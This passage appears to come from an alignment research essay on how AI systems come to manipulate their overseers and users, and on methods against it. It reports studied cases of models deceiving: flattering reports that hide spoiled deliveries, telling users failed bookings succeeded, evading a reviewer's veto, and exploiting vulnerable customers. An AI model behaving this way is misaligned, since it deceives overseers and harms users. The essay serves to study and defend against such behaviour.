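Another learner cooperated without an outer loop. It used Q-learning and counted only the current round's reward, but in three runs out of five it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so most of the rounds in which it cooperated began with the extra point it had earned by cooperating in the round before. This made cooperation look more rewarding than it was. A warehouse system that tallies which reports precede a larger budget could make the same mistake, and attribute to tonight's flattering report an increase that last week's flattering report had produced.

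Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that invests in one copy has moved to another by the time the benefit arrives, so another learner receives it. In the warehouse example, a system that flatters a manager on Monday is working for someone else on Tuesday. In tests, this reduced unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten learners and the shortest interval, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Like a short horizon, context swapping requires no description of the person.

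It didn't work in a news recommender simulated by Krueger and colleagues, in which users become more interested in whatever topic they are shown and use the service more if they like what they see. They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each and applied the outer loop every 10 steps. The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but the users' interests also changed faster and further, and a single type of user typically dominated the audience within a few hundred steps. The outer loop increased these shifts only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Among less accurate ones, it was associated with smaller shifts.

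Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used a version of this simulation to test path-specific objectives. It had 10 types of user and 10 types of article, so the users' preferences were a table of 100 numbers. The researchers treated these preferences as delicate, but not loyalty to the service. They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds for 2,000 steps each, again with the outer loop every 10 steps.

Three changes to the score that the outer loop used to choose between recommenders each reduced the drift in preferences. The first scored recommenders as if preferences had stayed at their starting values. The second scored them as if each user's favourite topic had grown slightly more popular at every step. The third used a simulation of what preferences would have become under random recommendations, and it reduced drift marginally more than the others. None of the changes meaningfully harmed accuracy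 or affected how loyalty developed, and each added less than 15 per cent to the training time.

The simulated users' preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users always grew fonder of what they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they showed users the same topics more often. Context swapping slowed the drift at first, but only because it slowed learning. In the end it improved accuracy and led to more drift. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt add that context swapping returns each learner to the same environment after a fixed number of steps, so it weakens the incentive without removing it.

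The result is good evidence that the objective can easily remove a known incentive once someone has the right table of preferences. The researchers had this table because they wrote the simulated users themselves, but no such table exists for a real overseer to copy into the score.

### Explaining something difficult

If the method works, the system has nothing to gain from what its overseer believes, and Byrnes doubts that such a system could explain anything difficult to her. He thinks the most important use of very capable AI will be to work out surprising truths, particularly about AI safety, and help people understand them. A good teacher notices where a listener is confused and plans how to clear up the confusion. Byrnes wants an AI that does this in the manner of a "disagreeable nerd". Such planning is optimisation aimed at a person's beliefs, and because beliefs and desires are entangled,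 it will also affect what the person wants.

Suppose the manager wants to switch to a cheaper supplier, and the system has worked out that the new supplier's packaging will fail in August. Under the path-specific objective, her beliefs are the delicate state, and the default is to say nothing. The system scores every explanation as if she had learned nothing from it, so a clear explanation scores no higher than a confusing one. If writing an explanation lowers its score at all, the system does best by saying nothing. The counterfactual oracle never scores an answer that somebody has read. MONA could reward a good explanation through approval, but it would equally reward one that only seemed good to the manager.

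A comment on Byrnes's post offers what is probably the best reply, which is to separate understanding from agreement. The AI would try to make sure that people fully understood the evidence and arguments it had found, but would be indifferent to the conclusion they reached. If it found strong arguments that some system was misaligned, it would explain them until people could follow them. If people followed them and dismissed them anyway out of prejudice, it would leave the matter there. In the notation used above, one could divide Z into the manager's grasp of the arguments, G, and her conclusion, C, and maximise

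E[U(a, G_a, C_ā)],

where U includes a reward for her grasp of the arguments. An explanation then earns credit for what it helps her to understand, while the score treats her conclusion as whatever it would have been under the default.

This answers much of the objection, because a teacher can care a great deal whether a pupil follows a proof without minding whether she likes the theorem. However, the designers have a harder task than under the original objective. They have to distinguish a manager who hasn't followed the argument about packaging from one who has followed it and disagrees, when both may sign the contract. The system also chooses which arguments to explain, and although it has no reason to favour one conclusion, it has no particular reason to give a balanced selection. Another commenter observes that a conspiracy theorist is just as keen for people to understand his theory,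 and that it is hard for a teacher to tell which kind he is.

A commenter also suggests letting an AI influence beliefs only in certain permitted ways, mostly with a short horizon. The AI would answer the question it was given without considering what people might do with the answer. If it had concerns about their plans, it would usually say so in an open note they could understand, rather than adjust its wording to get the decision it preferred. The commenter accepts that this would reduce quality somewhat.

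The two suggestions can be combined. The system could earn points if the manager, after reading the report, can say why the packaging will fail. Its score would not depend on whether she then cancels the contract or presses the button, so it would have an incentive to improve her understanding tonight but none to influence her decision. Someone would still have to choose the questions she ought to be able to answer. If those questions covered only totals, the system could get full marks with a report that leaves out the spoiled deliveries.

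## Whether a system without a model of people can manipulate a particular person

Indifference methods and path-specific objectives leave a system's knowledge alone and change what it gains by using that knowledge. A designer could instead try to keep the system from learning enough about its overseer to mislead her. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Targeted manipulation requires information about its target, such as which mistakes she tends to make and what reassures her.
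2. A system without a human model lacks this information.
3. Such a system therefore cannot carry out targeted manipulation.

The argument comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, but Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that a good psychological model of humans makes it much easier for a system to manipulate people or hide its activities from them, not that manipulation is impossible without one. With such a model, the system can work out what mistakes people might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they might respond to what it does.

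*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, describes a similar design. This AI may model minds only in ways its designers have approved, partly to keep it from manipulating its programmers. It could understand materials and machines extremely well while knowing little about them. The designers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a human or anything that humans partly affect. In the warehouse, that would include the budget, the delivery times and arguably the layout of the shelves. The entry calls the restriction very severe. A commenter doubts that it would make the problem much easier, because an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people probably has a deep flaw that will cause trouble in another way.

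### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine people using a very capable AI system to design mass transit for a new city. They first run it in a sandbox on data about invented cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look reasonable, and the system produces arguments and measurements in their favour. Whether this should satisfy the reviewers depends partly on what information the system has about them. If it has information about transit but none about its reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. If it also has information about what they tend to approve of, it may have tailored the design to win their approval.

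Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and the reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, they mistakenly approve 10 per cent of the bad designs as well. An approved design is then good with probability

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

If the system knows what reviewers look for, and 80 per cent of its bad designs get past them, the probability is

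0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 0.53.

The reviewers started at one half, so their approval has told them almost nothing.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's mark reflects how well they know the subject if they have studied it, but if they have studied only past papers, the mark reflects how well they pass exams, and the higher it is, the weaker it is as evidence that they know the subject. Exams and audits both work best when whoever is being tested hasn't prepared for that particular test. The warehouse manager carries out a small audit every evening when she decides whether to press the button. A reassuring report is better evidence that all is well if the system that wrote it has no model of what reassures her.

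The benefit disappears if lacking a model of people makes the system much worse at its job. A transit-design system without one may have no information about when people travel to work. Suppose that, as a result, only one of its designs in ten is good. Even if reviewers approve 90 per cent of good designs and reject 90 per cent of bad ones, the probability that an approved design is good is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, slightly lower than for the system that had a model of how to please them. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it seems difficult even to specify the transit task without modelling humans at all.

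### How close modelling is to manipulating

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. A bug or a misunderstanding can lead designers to build a system slightly different from the one they intended, so systems similar to the intended one should be safe too. They argue that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that predicts the manager's reactions in order to write clearer reports would need only a small change to use the same predictions to keep her from noticing spoiled deliveries, while a system that cannot predict her reactions would need a much larger one.

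A commenter on the essay thought this sounded like magical thinking and offered a counterexample. Taylor, a data scientist for a police department, notices that detectives waste a lot of time on crimes that nobody solves. Taylor wants to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, on past cases to predict which new ones are solvable. It would be odd to advise Taylor against this on the grounds that the formula is too close to a system that attempts the perfect crime.

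Taylor's formula contains information that a criminal could use, since it shows which features correlate with unsolved crimes. But it has no goal and takes no action, so a bug would make its predictions worse without causing it to commit burglaries. The example shows that information about people is dangerous only when combined with something that chooses actions for their results. This is less reassuring for the warehouse system, because that system already chooses its reports and orders by their effect on its score.

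By his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant had a clearer idea of what "close" should mean. He still thought that a system might slip from modelling people into manipulating them, but he was now more concerned about whether anyone could tell modelling from manipulation. A system working out how to explain a problem to the manager and one working out how to hide it from her both predict what she will think. He saw no hope of telling two such systems apart, so he wanted to rule out all thinking about people.

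On this reading, the police example no longer counts against the claim. Anyone can read the weights in a logistic regression and see that it contains no plan for a crime. Garrabrant had in mind large neural networks, which are much harder to read.

### What a system without human models gives up

Shah's main objection to the essay was that useful systems need information about what people want. Each bit halves the range of behaviours a system might adopt, so twenty bits would pick out one behaviour from about a million. A rule against large side effects supplies only a few bits. Shah argued that the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, and that a system that does this understands people well enough to model them. Kumar and Garrabrant partly concede the point, writing that even if a system without human models could prove theorems or build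 things atom by atom, it isn't obvious how to use this ability to bring about a better future.

How much worse a system performs without a model of people depends on the task and on which people it has to know about. The warehouse system needs to know a lot about what customers buy, but it can order stock sensibly without knowing how the manager reads a report. It could therefore model its customers and still pose little risk of targeted manipulation to its overseer.

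Shah also objected that leaving out human models means giving up human feedback on a system's reasoning. The system's way of reasoning would then have to come from something like an evolutionary search, and people might not understand it. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger but was unsure which of the two dangers was greater. He thought researchers should work on both because they are so different. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was at least a hundred times more likely to work as an overall plan.

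They also discussed whether a system's ignorance of people would last. Shah mostly accepted the protective argument for systems somewhat more capable than humans. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could learn this quickly and then act against them. A system that lacks information about people when its designers test it may therefore have that information a month later.

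### A learner that keeps only averages

A system can have enough information to target people without learning anything about psychology. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 20 of whom are susceptible to flattery. A simple program chooses between honest and flattering answers and counts how often users approve of each.

| Answer | 20 susceptible users | 980 other users | All 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
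| Honest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.508 |

If the program keeps one average for each kind of answer, it will give everyone honest answers, because their average approval is 0.7, compared with 0.508 for flattering ones. Now suppose that the susceptible users all have green profile pictures and nobody else does. If the program keeps separate averages for green and other pictures, it will flatter those 20 people and give the remaining 980 honest answers. It then gets 704 approvals per 1,000 answers, compared with 700 if it gives everyone honest answers.

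The program stores four averages. It does not represent beliefs or the possibility that flattery is untrue, and it would behave the same way if the "users" were slot machines with different odds. It still directs a harmful kind of answer at the people vulnerable to it.

The marker doesn't have to pick out only susceptible users. If 15 other users also have green pictures, flattery gets approval from the green group at a rate of about 0.73, so the program flatters all 35. If 30 others have them, the rate falls to 0.66 and the program is honest with everyone. With these numbers, flattery gets more approval than honesty whenever more than half of the people with the marker are susceptible.

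The example supports the premise that targeting requires information, since the program can do nothing without the marker and the averages. But it casts doubt on the premise that a system without a human model lacks such information. The program has only one of the grades of representation described earlier, a table of which outputs win approval. If we count that table as a human model, the example does not refute the second premise, but almost every system that learns from people's ratings will then have a human model. If we require something richer, such as a model of beliefs, the second premise is false.

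A richer model would still make the program more dangerous. With only averages, it has to try flattery on the green group before it can learn that flattery works. About a hundred answers of each kind (five of each per susceptible user) would be enough, since the observed rates would typically be off by three to five percentage points and the gap between them is 20 points. The program also cannot invent a new lie, or recognise a susceptible person whose picture is a new colour. A system that understood why people like flattery might do both the first time it met someone.

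A program that serves a single overseer doesn't even need a marker. Every average it keeps is about her, so whatever it learns to do fits her. The warehouse system's tally of reports is an example, and it fits its manager even if most other managers would have objected to the flattering reports.

### What user feedback selected for in language models

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested something similar with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. Each round of training used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The simulated users asked for help with personal problems, for bookings that always failed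 because of a technical error, for advice on risky actions, or for views on politics.

When every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and it encouraged people who wanted to keep drinking or gambling. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the personal conversations gameable, the same share as in the example with the averages. A short description of each user suggested they were either gullible or independent-minded. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among the gullible users and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else.

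The word "gullible" may have revealed which users were gameable, so Williams and colleagues also tried descriptions that differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. With equal numbers of each, the model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. They suggest that a model may be especially careful with someone it has been told is gullible, and so take longer to learn that harmful replies are rewarded.

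In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent with other users.

After training in which 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. General tests rarely include the particular cue that triggers the behaviour.

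These models had learned a great deal about people before the experiment began, so the results show what user feedback selects for, but not what a system without a model of people would do. The colour result comes closest to showing that. The model could not have inferred from its earlier knowledge of people that liking red goes with rewarding bad advice, so it must have learned this from the ratings, much as the program with the averages would. But it could already encourage a gambler, while a system without any knowledge of people would have had to find the right words by chance.

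Williams and colleagues also support the protective argument by noting that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it cannot target any of them individually. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. This protection weakens when annotators talk to the model, because the conversation reveals things about them. An overseer who answers the system's reports every evening reveals things in the same way.

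The experiment used simulated users, but there is also evidence from real users that approval can reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

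This episode is weaker evidence about targeting particular people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a single default personality for 500 million weekly users, and the company reported a general shift in the model's behaviour. However, it said the memory feature, which stores facts about a user, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

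Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could lead users to false beliefs, judgements that weren't really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than usual. The researchers also found that a preference model, which scores answers during training, did not reliably discourage such replies. The data are observational, so they cannot show that ratings caused the behaviour, but they suggest that some real users, like the simulated ones, approve of answers that may harm them.

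A system that already has a model of people can target a particular person without learning from that person's ratings. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single instruction caused the targeting. The researchers first recorded which of two options each of 15 language models recommended in 540 everyday choices. They then told each model, in instructions the customer couldn't see, to get the customer to take the other option. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. With it, the model cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

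Each customer message disclosed a vulnerability or stated the opposite, for example that money was extremely tight or that it wasn't an issue. Jiang and colleagues measured how much the instruction increased the models' use of the customer's situation to pressure them, and compared the increase for vulnerable customers with the increase for the others. Across the nine open-source models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers with money trouble and 6.7 points larger for those in distress. It was slightly smaller for customers who said they didn't understand the subject, and no different for those who had nobody to talk to. Altogether, 12 of the 15 models used distress or money trouble in this way. The study did not test whether real customers would have followed the advice.

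Two recent GPT models showed no significant targeting of this kind. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the hidden option. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in 31 per cent of replies to the open instruction, but was less likely to use a customer's finances to persuade them when they were short of money. Both models presumably represent what it means to be short of money, so having a model of people doesn't make targeting inevitable.

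Jiang and colleagues also tested how well an observer can recognise exploitation, which bears on Garrabrant's worry. Detectors trained for this task judged replies that promoted the hidden option. They distinguished exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk 79 per cent of the time from the reply alone, and 83 per cent when they also had the customer's message. General-purpose language models averaged at most 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Two human annotators judged whether replies promoting the hidden option came from an operator's goal. When the assistant had been told to hide its goal, they were right 56 and 66 per cent of the time. These observers saw only the conversation. Someone who could examine the model's internals might do better, but Garrabrant doubted that this would be enough.

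### Selection by developers

Even if designers keep all information about the overseer out of training and give the system no feedback from her, the outer-loop optimisation described earlier remains, because the designers will still discard versions that look bad to them. Avoiding human models therefore doesn't make an audit fully independent, but Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts only when people review a version.

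We can again compare the two pressures by counting bits. Picking one version out of N supplies at most log₂ N bits about the person who picks, which is about 3.3 bits for ten versions and 10 bits for a thousand. Ten rounds of review therefore cannot give a system much information about the manager's habits. A million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could supply up to a million bits, though in practice they would supply far fewer.

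A few bits can still do harm if the flaw is already common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when a developer generates N answers, scores them with a learned reward and keeps the best one, without further training. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with a user's mistake and 0 for one that doesn't, and let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Compared with taking a single answer at random, the selection changes the rate of agreement by

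N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest scores. Suppose one answer in five agrees with the user's mistake and these always score highest. The best of N answers will then agree with the mistake unless all N are honest, which has probability 0.8^N. The chance of picking an agreeing answer rises from 20 per cent with one answer to 59 per cent with four and 89 per cent with ten.

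Selection can also reduce manipulation. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score answers to factual questions in which the user had suggested something false. For 30 to 40 per cent of these prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Similarly, developers who can recognise misleading reports will make them rarer by rejecting them.

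The arithmetic is similar when developers choose between whole versions of a system. If one version in five writes glossy reports, and reviewers always prefer glossy reports, developers who try ten versions will probably end up with one that writes them. But if only one version in a million exploits a weakness peculiar to this manager, the chance of finding one in ten attempts is about 1 in 100,000. Selection by developers can easily spread flaws that appeal to most reviewers, but it is much less likely to produce manipulation aimed at one person in a system that knows nothing about her. Selection did fit orchids to their wasps without the orchids representing them, but it took a great many generations.

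OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update was partly a selection of this kind. OpenAI says its automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and launched the model because of the users' response. Users' approval therefore influenced both the training and the release decision. Training probably accounted for most of the sycophancy, since a single yes-or-no release decision can supply at most one bit of information.

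The pressure from reviews is weak only while they are infrequent. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, an automatic outer loop that selected learners at short intervals was enough to bring back incentives that a short horizon had hidden. Williams and colleagues added a reviewer to training, using another language model to veto harmful conversations before the chat model could learn from them. In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the chat model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The reviewing model often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

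## Influence that a system neither aims at nor detects

When the warehouse system's short report leaves out the spoiled deliveries, the manager's false belief is an incidental influence, meaning an effect on a person that doesn't raise the system's score and that nobody selected for. Removing incentives cannot prevent this effect, because no incentive caused it. Keeping the system ignorant of the manager doesn't prevent it either, and also leaves the system unable to notice it. In that case, the amount of harm depends largely on how easily she is misled.

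### Stability

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* claims safety only where the person's state is stable, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to have bad effects on it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a state that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

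They also borrow a distinction from computing. A website may make users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their code. This stops accidents but not an intruder, who can type the words too. A secret password would stop both. Removing an incentive is most useful for things that are protected only against accidents.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt know of no way to prove that something is stable, though a single harmful accident shows that it isn't. Anything open to manipulation can, by definition, be harmed by some behaviour, so no proof could cover everything a system might do. A claim of stability therefore has to specify a range of behaviour and rest on observation. They think such a claim might be reasonable for reward-computing code that engineers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. Their simulated readers were not stable, since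 the readers' tastes drifted even under random recommendations.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites that simulation as a sign that many real domains are unstable. The simulation is weak evidence, because its rules made users grow fonder of whatever they saw. It is still a reason to count side effects, as the paper's definition of an influence incentive does. The definition compares how a person's preferences develop under the best policy with how they would develop if the system did nothing, and counts any systematic difference, whatever its cause. Even a system rewarded purely for behaving at random can have an influence incentive in this sense, so the concept is closer to what Carey calls an impact incentive.

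*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines how easily political opinion moves, though the influence it studied was deliberate. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to versions of a chatbot they had already used for four weeks. One version argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other voters used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

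Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support. The covert group had little exposure, since the chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations and four in ten people never encountered it. But the third of users whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most chances to raise the subject met more than twice as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest, and their opinions moved no further.

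This is mildly encouraging. If a chatbot that tries to change an opinion through passing remarks barely succeeds, one that makes similar remarks without trying will probably do no better. But this inference doesn't extend much beyond passing remarks. Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to hold back so that users wouldn't become suspicious. A system that isn't trying to persuade anyone has no such reason to hold back, so it may put the same slant into every reply.

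The experiment also could not detect incidental influence from the ordinary chatbot. Both groups used the same underlying models, so any effect those models had on everyone's opinions cancels out of the comparison. Voters also have many other sources of information, unlike the manager.

### Control without an incentive

An influence can be systematic even when the diagram shows no incentive for it. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) demonstrates this for a method that Carey and colleagues proposed for recommender systems. Under that method, the system predicts clicks as though the user's opinions had not changed. In the paper's example, a system in a mobile game chooses a new player's first opponent and is scored on how much the player then spends on equipment.

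In the first version, the player knows that a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword are equally good. The system can match the player against a stronger opponent who carries either sword. A player who loses to the flashy sword blames the sword and buys one. The designers have the system predict spending as if the player still ranked the swords as they did before the match. The method works here because the system now predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it has no reason to prefer the opponent with the flashy sword.

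In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. Players handle a mace differently from a sword, so the match now changes both how they rank the weapons and which one they are learning to use.

| Opponent's weapon | Player learns to use | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Unchanged | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Favours the mace | Mace |
| Mace, as the method imagines it | Mace | Unchanged | Never observed |

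The method requires a prediction for the last row, but no player has ever been in that position. The system has to extrapolate, and the data allow more than one way of doing it. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20. Let r be 1 if the player's ranking favours the mace, and k be 1 if the player has learned to use it. In every match so far r and k have been equal, so the formula

spending = 5 + 15[wr + (1 − w)k]

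fits the data perfectly for any w between 0 and 1. The method then sets r back to 0. Predicted spending is 5 after the longsword match and 5 + 15(1 − w) after the mace match, so the system picks the mace unless w is exactly 1. If it divides the credit equally between ranking and skill, it predicts 12.5 for the mace.

The system pushes the player towards the mace as strongly as before, even though the player's ranking can no longer affect the score. Armstrong and Gorman trace the problem to mutual information. What the player has learned indicates how the player ranks the weapons, so the system can use that knowledge as a stand-in for the ranking. They expect this to undermine the method in general, though the method may still weaken the push. The same could happen in the warehouse if flattering reports also put optimistic figures into the manager's planning spreadsheet. A system that attributed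 her generous budgets to the spreadsheet would keep flattering her, even if it scored every report as though her beliefs had stayed the same.

One of the researchers behind the method replied in the comments that a variable can be influenced even without a control incentive. They had added "instrumental" to the term to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the danger was greater than this suggested, because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

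More varied data would help the system separate skill from ranking, for example if some players learned to use a mace in a tutorial, without losing to one. But players who change in only one of these respects may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on how this artist behaved.

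A commenter suggested treating the player's skill in the same way as the ranking, and then doing the same for any other route that was discovered. Each addition makes the system worse at raising spending. The commenter observed that it would eventually be easier to choose opponents with a random number generator.

### When drift has a direction

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) listed indifference among several partial techniques that at best turn an AI's manipulation of a person into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process".

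Suppose each evening's report moves the manager's confidence one unit up or down with equal probability, so that her confidence follows a random walk. After 400 evenings it will typically be about 20 units from where it started, since the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If 60 per cent of the steps go up, it will be about 80 units higher on average, so even a slight bias soon moves her confidence more than chance does.

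Whether there is a lean depends on two things. Suppose the system has N possible reports, chooses report i with probability pᵢ, and thereby changes her confidence by Δᵢ. The average change each evening is

(the plain average of the Δᵢ) + N · Cov(p, Δ),

where the covariance measures whether the reports the system favours are also the ones that raise her confidence.

The plain average depends only on the options available to the system. If every available post pushes readers the same way, readers will move that way whichever one the system chooses.

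The covariance depends on why the system makes its choices. Suppose a short report raises the manager's confidence by 1 and a full report lowers it by 1. The two effects average to zero, but a system that picks the short report nine times in ten raises her confidence by an average of 0.8 each evening. It prefers short reports only because they are short, but short reports also omit bad news. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give a more worrying case, in which the content that most interests a user would also happen to radicalise them.

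Armstrong's random walk is therefore a best case, which occurs only if the two terms are zero or cancel. Even then the manager isn't safe, because nothing pulls her confidence back. A symmetric random walk eventually reaches any given level, and some levels are hard to leave. If her confidence rises far enough, she may stop checking the shelves, and then she can't find out that she was wrong.

A similar problem about values comes up in the discussion under Armstrong's post. If an AI serves the user as they are now, that includes any beliefs it has accidentally changed. A commenter feared that small errors could compound this way.

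### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system can also influence people by making accurate predictions. Suppose the warehouse system forecasts the probability p that a supplier will fail. If p is at most 0.5, the manager keeps her orders with the supplier, which then fails with probability 0.1. If p is higher, she moves her orders elsewhere, and the loss of trade raises the probability of failure to 0.9. After each round of forecasts for many similar suppliers, engineers adjust the system so that its forecasts match how often the suppliers failed.

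If the first forecast is 0.4, the manager stays, one supplier in ten fails, and the forecast settles at 0.1. If the first forecast is 0.6, she leaves, nine in ten fail, and the forecast settles at 0.9. Both settled forecasts are correct and have the same expected squared error, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Minimizing the error therefore does not favor either, and whether most of the suppliers survive depends on the system's first forecast.

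The system could not detect this influence from its records, which would contain forecasts followed by matching outcomes, just as they would if nobody had read the forecasts. To discover that the failures depend on its forecasts, it would need a variable representing the manager's response, or data from occasions when she saw a different forecast.

Researchers call this performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that arise when people use it. (This differs from the sense in which a person's state is stable.) Both 0.1 and 0.9 are performatively stable. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable point if the loss function is well behaved and predictions affect the data weakly enough.

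For squared error, this means that the true probability must move by less than the forecast does. If suppliers failed with probability 0.3 + 0.4p after a forecast of p, a first forecast of 0.9 would lead to 0.66, then 0.564, and eventually 0.5. Any other first forecast would also lead to 0.5 eventually. In the original example, the condition fails because the manager's response jumps at one half.

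Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively optimal predictor, which has the lowest error after accounting for its own effect on the world. Aiming for this predictor would bring back the incentive to influence people. Suppose suppliers that lose the manager's business fail with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9. A forecast of 0.95 then has an expected squared error of 0.0475, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1. The optimal predictor drives suppliers out of business because their failure is easier to predict than their survival.

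The counterfactual oracle avoids both problems by earning points only on forecasts that nobody reads. But neither definition depends on whether it is better for the suppliers to survive.

### Penalising impact

A designer might try to limit every large effect, including effects on people, without describing people. One way is an impact penalty, which deducts points according to how much the world differs from how it would have been if the system had done nothing.

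Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, measures the difference by what the system could go on to achieve. The designers choose n auxiliary goals, which needn't have anything to do with the task. In one version, the reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the ordinary reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the most the system could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking the action. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects in a game based on Conway's Game of Life.

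This can protect an overseer's shutdown button. Jamming the button would let a system that would otherwise be shut down achieve far more of almost any goal, so jamming it carries a large penalty. The system doesn't need to be told what the button is for or who presses it.

The method works less well for the manager's beliefs. Suppose deliveries have spoiled, and the system could achieve 10 on some auxiliary goal if it keeps running and 0 if the manager stops it. She would press the stop button with probability 0.3 if she received no report, 0.9 after a candid report and 0.1 after a misleading one.

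| Report | Probability of a press | Attainable value | Change from no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 7 | 0 |
| Candid | 0.9 | 1 | 6 |
| Misleading | 0.1 | 9 | 2 |

The candid report gets three times the penalty of the misleading one because it changes her mind more, and silence gets no penalty. If she had already been suspicious and would have pressed with probability 0.8 without a report, the penalty would be 1 for the candid report and 7 for the misleading one. The penalty depends on how far a report moves her from what she would have done without it, not on whether the report is true.

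A penalty on changes in belief would have the same defect. If the manager initially puts the probability of spoilage at 0.5, a truthful report may raise her estimate to 0.9 and a false one may lower it to 0.1. Both reports change it by 0.4. To distinguish them, the designers would have to compare her belief with the state of the deliveries, which requires representing her belief in some way. Attainable utility preservation can also fail to penalize an incidental influence. If the manager's false belief doesn't affect what the system can do later, the short report gets no penalty.

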